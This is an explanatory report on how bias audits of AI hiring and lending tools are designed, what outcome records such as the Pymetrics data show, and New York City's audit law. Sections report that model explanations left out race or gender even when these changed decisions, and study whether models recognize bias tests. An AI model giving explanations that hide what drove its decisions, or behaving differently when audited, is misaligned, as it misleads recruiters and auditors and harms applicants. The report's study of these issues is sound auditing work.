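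How an audit signals a person's group may also matter. GPT 5.4 gave the Bocconi researchers a different result when they used names instead of stating the gender. Keita and colleagues changed descriptions along with names, so part of the salary gap they found comes from wording.

Audits sometimes disagree even when they use similar tasks and signals. Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit in September 2026 found no difference that remained statistically significant after correction. Another study, cited by Keita and colleagues, found gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates once the request included realistic details about the employer.

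## How the design of the test changes the result

An audit can make a model look biased, fair or biased in the other direction, depending on how the auditors pose the question. The audits with conflicting results differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Some researchers have therefore kept the applicants the same and changed one part of the test at a time.

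### Ratings, rankings and sums of money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the form of the question could explain the conflicting results, using charity appeals rather than hiring. Fourteen models judged 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. The names in the appeals signaled race and gender. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the same groups.

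In the ratings, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian applicants came 0.067 positions behind White applicants, and Black applicants did about as well as White applicants. An auditor who used only ratings would have reported a preference for Asian over White applicants, and one who used only rankings would have reported the opposite. Both gaps are tiny, since 0.067 positions is equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

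When the models divided money, the result depended on how similar the appeals were. In some groups, Lukk used the same appeal under four names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In others, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each story. With different stories, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121.

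Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate the disparities a model would produce in practice. But the averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so chance differences don't cancel out. If no model had a preference and chance alone gave the measured gaps a standard deviation of $150, their average size would still be about $120. Equal splits have no such variation. Rotating the names removes some of the chance variation, but part of the increase may still be noise.

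### Hiring, lending and emergency care

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to extend Lukk's reversal to hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. Their main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed direction between ratings and rankings.

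The researchers found no sign of a reversal. The gap differed between the two formats by only 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so it doesn't rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no test, the models advanced Black-named job applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

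The equivalence tests, with margins equal to Lukk's largest gaps, are stronger evidence.

| Field | Rating gap as large as Lukk's | Ranking penalty as large as Lukk's |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ruled out | Ruled out, after 12,000 extra ranked applications |
| Lending | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Emergency care | Ruled out | Not ruled out |

The ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in emergency care. Similarly, the analysis clearly detected disparities planted in the emergency rankings only when they were 0.25 positions or more.

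The results are also compatible with a small preference for Black applicants in ratings. The gap was 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of what Lukk found. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, which would be significant if it were the only test, but with 36 tests the lowest p-value had to be below 0.0014.

It is unclear why the two studies differ. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's charity appeals to their own five models, both gaps were in the same direction as Lukk's, but either could be due to chance. They suspect that something in the appeals causes the reversal. The studies could also differ because Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Their study used only 12 base profiles per field and signaled race and gender only through names, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of applicants or about signals such as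 dialect.

In medicine, the choice of model can matter far more than the patient's race. Young and Matthews tested 24 combinations of model and settings on pain treatment, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after correction. Yet the share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across the combinations. The null result is less precise for opioids than for pain ratings. In the first of their two studies, they could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

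### The order of the candidates

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine rankings. If an auditor always listed the White candidate first, a model that ignored names would appear to favor White candidates by more than Lukk's ranking gap.

Both studies used the usual remedy, which is to rotate the order so that each group appears in each place equally often. This removes the effect of order from the comparison between groups, but it doesn't help a candidate whom a real employer's software lists fourth.

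Vohra and Ravikiran say the order of candidates mattered as much as any demographic difference they measured. Being first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic gap was 0.049. But the interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so they could not establish which effect was larger.

The order of the applications matters most when a model has to rank applications that are identical except for the names. The applications give no good reason to rank one above another, so any consistent pattern must come from the names or the order. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties for this reason.

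### A false result from uneven groups

Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether rewording the instruction changed the hiring results. At first it seemed to change them a lot, because with both new wordings the models rated Black-named applicants more than 0.4 points lower than White-named ones.

The cause was a mistake in how the researchers assigned names to applications. The main test gave every application every name, but the smaller wording test gave each application only some of them, on a fixed schedule that tied race to particular applications. Similarly, if someone repeatedly goes through a stack of 12 applications, assigning names from four groups in the same order, each application only ever gets names from one group, because 12 is a multiple of 4.

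The applications with Black names were weaker. Under the original instruction, they had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. The researchers then reran the test with each group's names spread evenly across the applications.

| Instruction | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| First rewording, uneven groups | 3.01 | 3.43 |
| Second rewording, uneven groups | 3.05 | 3.48 |
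| First rewording, even groups | 3.23 | 3.17 |
| Second rewording, even groups | 3.27 | 3.24 |

The apparent bias disappeared when the groups were even. The new wordings made no measurable difference, but there were only two, both close to the original.

An auditor can catch this mistake by comparing the average quality of the applications assigned to each group. This check is especially important when the auditor analyzes only part of the data, because application quality can differ between groups in a subset even if it is balanced overall.

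### The wording of adverts and summaries

Changing the job advert can affect the result more than rewording the instruction does. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Some adverts used competitive language, such as "ambitious" and "decisive", and others used cooperative language.

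Women's average score was 7.53 with the cooperative adverts and 6.72 with the competitive ones. Men's scores fell less, from 7.11 to 6.85. The models therefore favored women by 0.42 points with the cooperative adverts and men by 0.13 with the competitive ones. The job titles also differed, but women's scores still fell by 0.69 points when the researchers showed only the descriptions.

For race, the researchers kept the job titles the same and compared adverts that welcomed underrepresented groups with adverts that stressed "cultural fit" and tradition.

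| Advert | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Cultural fit | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest average score with both the inclusive and the cultural-fit adverts. The cultural-fit wording mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had under the inclusive wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for candidates who are not White, because those candidates' scores fell the most.

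These effects are probably larger than an employer would see. The researchers stated the candidate's race or gender outright and gave no work history, so the models had almost nothing else to use.

Some employers have one model summarize a résumé and another score the summary, which can hide the effect of a name from an audit. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that evaluated the applicant's fit for the job. Two models then scored the full résumé, the full summary or only the fourth sentence.

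When the models scored résumés, some racial groups consistently did better than others, but the differences were close to zero when the models scored only the fourth sentence. This is expected because the summaries almost never included the name.

But individual results became less stable. Each application had eight versions, and the passing score was 6 out of 10. When GPT-4o-mini scored the résumés, one version passed and the other failed in 5.6% of pairs from the same application. That share rose to 8.8% when it scored only the evaluative sentence. With Gemma, an open model from Google, the share rose from 2.9% to 10.2%.

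An audit that compares group averages would miss these changes because they favor no group consistently. But the name does not cause all of them. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the wording of the evaluation changed sharply between names, it also changed sharply when the researchers ran the same name again. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using such repeat runs to find unstable cases for a person to review, which requires no information about race or gender.

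### Company details and stricter selection

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps when the request was more realistic. The researchers gave models about 120 real résumés from information technology, with names and pronouns that signaled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. They then added an employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

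The table shows the results for race with and without details about Meta. A positive gap favors Black candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, basic request | Gap, with company details | Share accepted, basic request | Share accepted, with company details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
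| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Once the request included the company details, all seven models also favored women by 0.3 to 6.8 points. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, so they removed it for three of the models, but the gaps stayed about the same. They also found gaps in the same direction with details from General Motors and Palantir.

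Part of the increase probably comes from stricter selection. A model that accepts 95% of candidates has few borderline cases in which a name could change the decision. If Mistral's scores follow a bell curve, the same preference that produced its 1.9-point gap would produce a gap of about 3.5 points if the model accepted only 40% of candidates. The measured gap was 11.6 points, so the company details must have done more than make the model stricter.

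Every request in these tests also included one of four instructions against bias. One was a brief reminder of the law, and another told the model that favoring any group "regardless of direction" was wrong. Even with this second instruction, the gap for race ranged from 2.8 to 13.0 points across the seven models when the request included Meta's details. The instructions failed to prevent unequal treatment, but the researchers didn't test the models without them, so the results don't show whether or how the instructions changed the gap.

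Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer sometimes reduced the gap in acceptance rates. Gemini's gap fell from 8.4 points to 0.2, but its acceptance rate also rose to 87%. When the researchers told it to accept only exceptional candidates, the rate fell to 47% and the gap rose to 7.2 points. GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by 3.8 points when it gave reasons. With the stricter instruction, it accepted 22.3% of Black candidates and 17.7% of White ones, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

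*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of 18 models in Singapore, found that asking for reasons did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models.

Other studies support the direction of these gaps more than their size. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on Karvonen and Marks's résumé data and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favor of Black and female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found the same preferences across 29 models, along with a penalty for disabled candidates.

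A realistic test does not always produce a large gap. Gao and colleagues used real job adverts to audit fourteen models, and GPT-3.5 favored White names by only about 2 points. Karvonen and Marks added company descriptions but usually no detailed job description, so their requests were incomplete. To learn how its own tool behaves, an employer would need to test it with the instruction, advert and acceptance rate it actually uses.

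### What the models' reasons leave out

A recruiter may not be able to detect discrimination by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined the explanations from tests where models had favored one group. They used a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

In one test with its reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4 favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or gender, but none of its reasoning for these decisions acknowledged either.

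In one example, the model read the same résumé, which described long experience in military IT, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It accepted Williams because her skills were "transferable" to a private company, but rejected Baker partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one of them.

A single pair like this could differ by chance, and some of the 63 decisions might have changed even if the name had stayed the same. But chance is unlikely to account for the whole gap, so the explanations must have left out something that influenced the decisions.

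Models sometimes mention traits such as race and gender in their responses. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for influences that models rarely cite, so they excluded a trait if the model cited it in more than 30% of the responses they checked. This rule excluded many tests of race and gender. Even a remark that gender was not a factor counted as citing it, so a mention does not prove that the trait affected the decision.

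A similar omission occurred in lending. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion. In one case, the model treated the same level of debt as a serious problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

An explanation that cites race is a good reason to investigate, but an explanation that omits race is weak evidence of equal treatment. Comparing the decisions on matched applications is a more reliable check.

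### Whether models recognize the test

Four applications that differ only in the applicant's name are an obvious test of bias, and a model that recognizes the test may answer more carefully than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models recognized it by showing each one a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for, once with a list of possible answers and once without.

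One study compared four kinds of ranking request. Two used the same application four times, and two used different applications. In each pair, one version had names from four racial groups, while the other had names from only one and so could not reveal racial bias.

| Applications | Names | All four ranked equally | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in the model's own words |
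|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | One group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different | Four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different | One group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models can clearly identify an obvious bias test when asked, but having them choose from a list of answers exaggerates how often they recognize a disguised one. With the list, they labeled 74% of the requests in the last row as bias tests, even though those requests contained no racial comparison. Without it, they rarely labeled a request with different applications as a bias test.

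The models gave equal ranks whenever the applications were almost identical, including when only a hobby or neighborhood differed. They may have done so because they recognized a test, or because equal ranks are the correct answer for such applications and the instruction allowed them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nearly all of these requests looked like tests and every one produced equal ranks.

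Lukk suggests that equal splitting is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split money equally when appeals differed only in why the person needed help, even though those tests were just as obvious. But unlike a name, the reason for someone's need can justify giving more or less money. The hobby is a better comparison, and the models gave equal ranks every time in that test.

To find out whether recognizing a test changes how models rank applicants, researchers would have to vary how much a request looks like a test while keeping the applicants the same. For instance, they could place identical applications among many ordinary ones and check whether the models still ranked them equally.

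Models may be less likely to recognize a bias test when an audit presents one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did. When the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study were shown one application and described the task in their own words, they never called it a bias test. When they chose from a list of answers, the share of responses that identified a bias test ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither result shows what influenced the original decision, because the models answered the question about the test in a separate session.

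## What outcome records from hiring tools add

A name-swapping test of a language model leaves out much of what determines an applicant's result. A vendor's product may combine the model with software that extracts skills, rejects anyone without a required license and turns scores into recommendations. Outside researchers usually test only the model. A vendor could run matched applications through its whole product, but the invented applicants might differ from real ones. A name-swapping test also misses the effect of any signal the experimenter did not change, and it does not measure whether an employer follows, ignores or overrules the model's answer.

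A vendor's records of who applied and who advanced fill some of these gaps, because they reflect everything that influenced the tool's recommendations.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

When there are more than two groups, the impact ratio compares each group's selection rate with the highest one. Suppose 100 Black and 300 White people apply for a job, and a tool recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 165 of the White ones. The selection rates are 40% and 55%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73.

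That is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it is based on very few applicants or if a special recruiting program has brought in an unusual pool of candidates from one group.

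The accompanying significance test uses the same counts. In the example, the tool recommended 205 of 400 applicants, or 51.25%. If both groups had the same chance of a recommendation, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

√(0.5125 × 0.4875 × (1/100 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.058

The observed difference of 0.15 is 0.15 / 0.058 ≈ 2.6 standard errors. That exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, so this job fails both the four-fifths rule and the significance test. With 20 Black and 60 White applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.73, but the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors, so the employer could not rule out chance.

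The rule's legal future is uncertain. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion from June, argues that the guidelines push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid unequal totals. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. In its agenda, it projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would not change other agencies' use of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. The impact ratio remains a useful description of a tool's results whatever happens to the rule.

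### Four million applications to one vendor

The largest body of such records comes from Pymetrics, a company that sold screening models to large employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

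These models scored applicants on how they played 12 or 16 short online games, not on résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model, Pymetrics had at least 50 of a client's current employees in the job play the games, and trained the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in the Pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation and a lower one as a rejection, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at people the model did not recommend. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applications.

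Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it, and its own researchers had found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same answer when they pooled all the positions. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of

0.525 / 0.583 ≈ 0.90

which passes the four-fifths rule. Chance cannot explain the difference. The paper's totals imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from White ones, and with numbers that large, a gap of 5.8 points is roughly 40 standard errors. It passes only because it is smaller than the rule's threshold.

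The researchers then tested each position separately, in line with the federal guidelines for assessing a job's selection process. They flagged a position if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, 82 of the 772 (10.6%) still did.

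| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Somewhat more than 5% of these findings may be false alarms even after the correction, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best at that position, and which group does best is partly luck. But luck would not produce adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions and against White applicants at only four.

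Gender gaps were much rarer. Seventeen positions had adverse impact against women and one against men.

The 82 positions made up 10.6% of those tested but received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. They averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most about 170 at the other positions tested. A position with more applications gives the significance test more data, so the researchers were more likely to detect a gap there than at a position with few.

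The 25.87% is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives it as the share of Black applicants. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions, but not all of them lost a recommendation because of the gap. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, or about 29 in every 100.

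### How pooling hides a gap

A large gap at one job can disappear into a total dominated by other jobs. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.50 |
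| Both together | 270 of 500 (54%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.90 |

The bank's model recommends Black applicants half as often as White ones, but the pooled ratio is 0.90, the same as in the Pymetrics data.

Dilution fits the numbers better than Stanford HAI's explanation, in which a tool favors Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavors them for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Cancellation can happen, but it is probably not the main reason here, since so few positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Adding back the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for White applicants, so the 82 positions are enough to account for the whole pooled gap.

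Averages across similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. The average ratio for Black applicants was above the 0.8 threshold in every occupational group that the researchers listed except architecture and engineering, where they could test only eight positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average was 0.81, but eight of the 48 positions had adverse impact after correction.

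Pooling records across jobs can also create a gap between groups that no employer produced. Suppose 20% of applicants from each group are accepted for one job and 80% for another. If 80 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 White applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, 32 Black and 68 White applicants will be accepted. The pooled ratio of Black to White acceptance rates is 0.47, although both groups have the same acceptance rate for each job.

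A vendor with many clients can thus report very different figures from the same records, which matters wherever a law requires companies to publish impact ratios. But when the data is split, some positions have too few applicants for a reliable test. In that case, the guidelines let an employer add evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere.

### Rejected everywhere

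Because each applicant had a single ID across employers, the researchers could also count people whom the models rejected at every position they applied for. An employer sees only its own rejection, and the applicant, who sees all of them, may not know that one vendor supplied the scores.

When employers share a screening tool, more applicants can be rejected by all of them, even if no employer's rejection rate rises. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, 16% of the people who apply to both will get two rejections (0.4 × 0.4). If both use the same model and the same data about each applicant, 40% will.

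Employers using Pymetrics occasionally shared a model. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few people applied to two positions with the same one. More often, different models scored the same game results, because applicants could play the games only once every 330 days and the vendor reused their results for each new application in that period. Someone who played on a bad day or over a poor connection might be judged on that result by several employers for most of a year.

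Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the models rejected about 10% at all four. If the decisions were unrelated, about 3% would be rejected at all four, given the average rejection rate of 41.8% (0.418⁴). Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications they examined, the models rejected more people at every position they applied to than this baseline predicted. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected about 21 of them (4%) at all ten.

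The researchers attribute the excess to reliance on a single vendor, but differences between applicants can also produce an excess, because weak candidates get more rejections than strong ones even from unrelated employers. Suppose half of applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at any job and the other half have a 60% chance. The average is 40%, but with two unrelated employers, 20% of applicants would get rejections from both ((0.04 + 0.36) / 2), compared with 16% if everyone had a 40% chance.

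For comparison, the researchers used the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large employers, treating résumés with the same name and the same tested characteristics as one person. The number of people rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. This is weaker support than it seems, because Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary far more, so rejections would fall more heavily on the same people, whoever screened them. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of information about applicants' quality affects this finding. A better comparison would follow real applicants who applied both to employers that shared a vendor and to employers that did not.

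A simulation showed that even people rejected everywhere they applied were acceptable to some models. The researchers asked Pymetrics to run the stored game results of 1,000 random applicants through 495 of its models, and got usable results for 939 people. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers also limited each person to models for related positions. An applicant then had to try 25 models before the chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A recommendation only gives the applicant a chance that a recruiter will read the application.

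### What the records leave out

The Pymetrics data end in 2022, and none of the models was a language model. An employer cannot use the results to predict how a chatbot would rate résumés today, or whether another vendor's games would produce the same gaps. The results are evidence that a tool can pass a vendor's checks and still have adverse impact for particular jobs.

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether Pymetrics could ask for it, and some applicants may have declined to answer. The missing data left more than half of the 1,746 positions untestable for adverse impact against Black applicants, and the 10.6% describes only the rest. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the gaps made them undercount the people and positions affected. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who reported their race scored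 differently from those who did not.

Many of the applicants also lived outside the United States. The most common city in the data was London, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force.

The researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. Under the federal guidelines, agencies usually look first at the whole selection process for a job and do not normally pursue a single stage if the overall result shows no adverse impact. An employer could make up for a gap in the recommendations at a later stage, but hardly for people whose applications nobody read. The analysis also does not capture that some employers sorted applicants into three or five bands instead of two.

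The data also don't show whether the scores predicted job performance. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that people with higher scores do better work. Without that evidence, no one can tell whether a gap came from excluding capable people or from a difference relevant to the job.

Other researchers have followed applicants past the screening stage. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruiting firm and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice of the two. People made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job 30 days later. Staying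 for a month is a crude measure of performance, but it shows whether a hiring decision worked out. The article's only evidence on discrimination is a survey in which applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an AI interview, and earlier experiments on perception found that applicants are poor judges of discrimination.

### Unequal results without unequal treatment

The Pymetrics models scored applicants on gameplay and did not use their names. If an auditor had submitted the same game results under a White name and a Black name, the two scores would have been identical. Yet 82 positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. A name-swapping test that finds no gap therefore cannot rule out disparate impact, however many pairs it includes.

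A gap in selection rates also does not prove disparate treatment, as the delivery firm's rule on employment gaps showed. Two groups may play the games differently because one has more practice with online games, because recruiters attracted less experienced applicants from the other, or because the groups differ in a skill the job requires. All three causes could produce the same selection rates.

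A company's choice of employees as examples for the model could also create a gap. If the 50 employees whose play the model learned from were mostly White, and played in a way more common among White applicants for reasons unrelated to their work, the model would favor that style. Bommasani and colleagues did not have the information to test this. Removing bias during development may not prevent such a gap, because a model can produce equal results for the people used to check it but unequal results for people who later apply for a particular job.

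US courts were dealing with a similar problem long before AI. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, as the Office of Legal Counsel recounts. Swapping the names on two diplomas would not have revealed the requirements' unequal effect. Showing the problem took evidence of how many people from each group the requirements excluded and whether they helped the company find better workers.

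## What evidence a bias audit should have to provide

The best-known law on AI hiring audits requires only outcome records, not tests with matched applications. These two kinds of evidence support different claims about a hiring tool, so an employer can comply with the law and still not know whether the tool treats equally qualified applicants alike.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's detailed rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

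The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the employer treats the output as one factor among several, the law may not cover the tool, even though recruiters tend to follow biased recommendations.

The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), available in AGORA, specifies the calculations for a bias audit. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If it scores candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares in the same way.

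Using the median score as the cutoff can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, then women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

The auditor may combine several employers' records and doesn't have to separate the results by position. The rule doesn't require a significance test, matched applications or evidence that people with higher scores do better work. It also leaves out age and disability, which are both at issue in the lawsuit against Workday.

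Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for bias audits. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers do not have to act on the results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

### What the published audits contained

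Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted candidate notices. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published in 44 reports, which were all the researchers could find up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but no ratio comparing men and women by sex alone was that low.

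That seems to conflict with an earlier collection of 13 reports, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be right because each audit contains many ratios. Two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations give 23 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% (1 − 0.96²³) of audits would contain at least one ratio that low. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially for a small group.

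Some audits could not have detected bias. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rule allows if there are too few records. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random-number function, so the results did not measure how the tool scores people.

Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 60% of White applicants and 100 of the 200 applicants who identified themselves as Black. The reported ratio is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. Gerchick and colleagues calculate limits by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that either none or all of them advanced, with the other groups' rates unchanged:

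Lowest ratio: (100 / 300) / 0.60 ≈ 0.56

Highest ratio: (200 / 300) / 0.60 ≈ 1.11

In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants advanced, which the rule does not require. If 55 of the 100 did, the ratio would be lowest if the 45 who failed were all Black and the 55 who advanced were not, and highest if the reverse were true:

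Lowest ratio: (100 / 245) / 0.60 ≈ 0.68

Highest ratio: (155 / 255) / 0.60 ≈ 1.01

New York City has done little to enforce its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025. City officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about AI hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

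The EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, ending a requirement from 1966 (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The city's audit rule takes its categories from the federal form for that data, so the city may have to define its own.

### Europe, California and federal law

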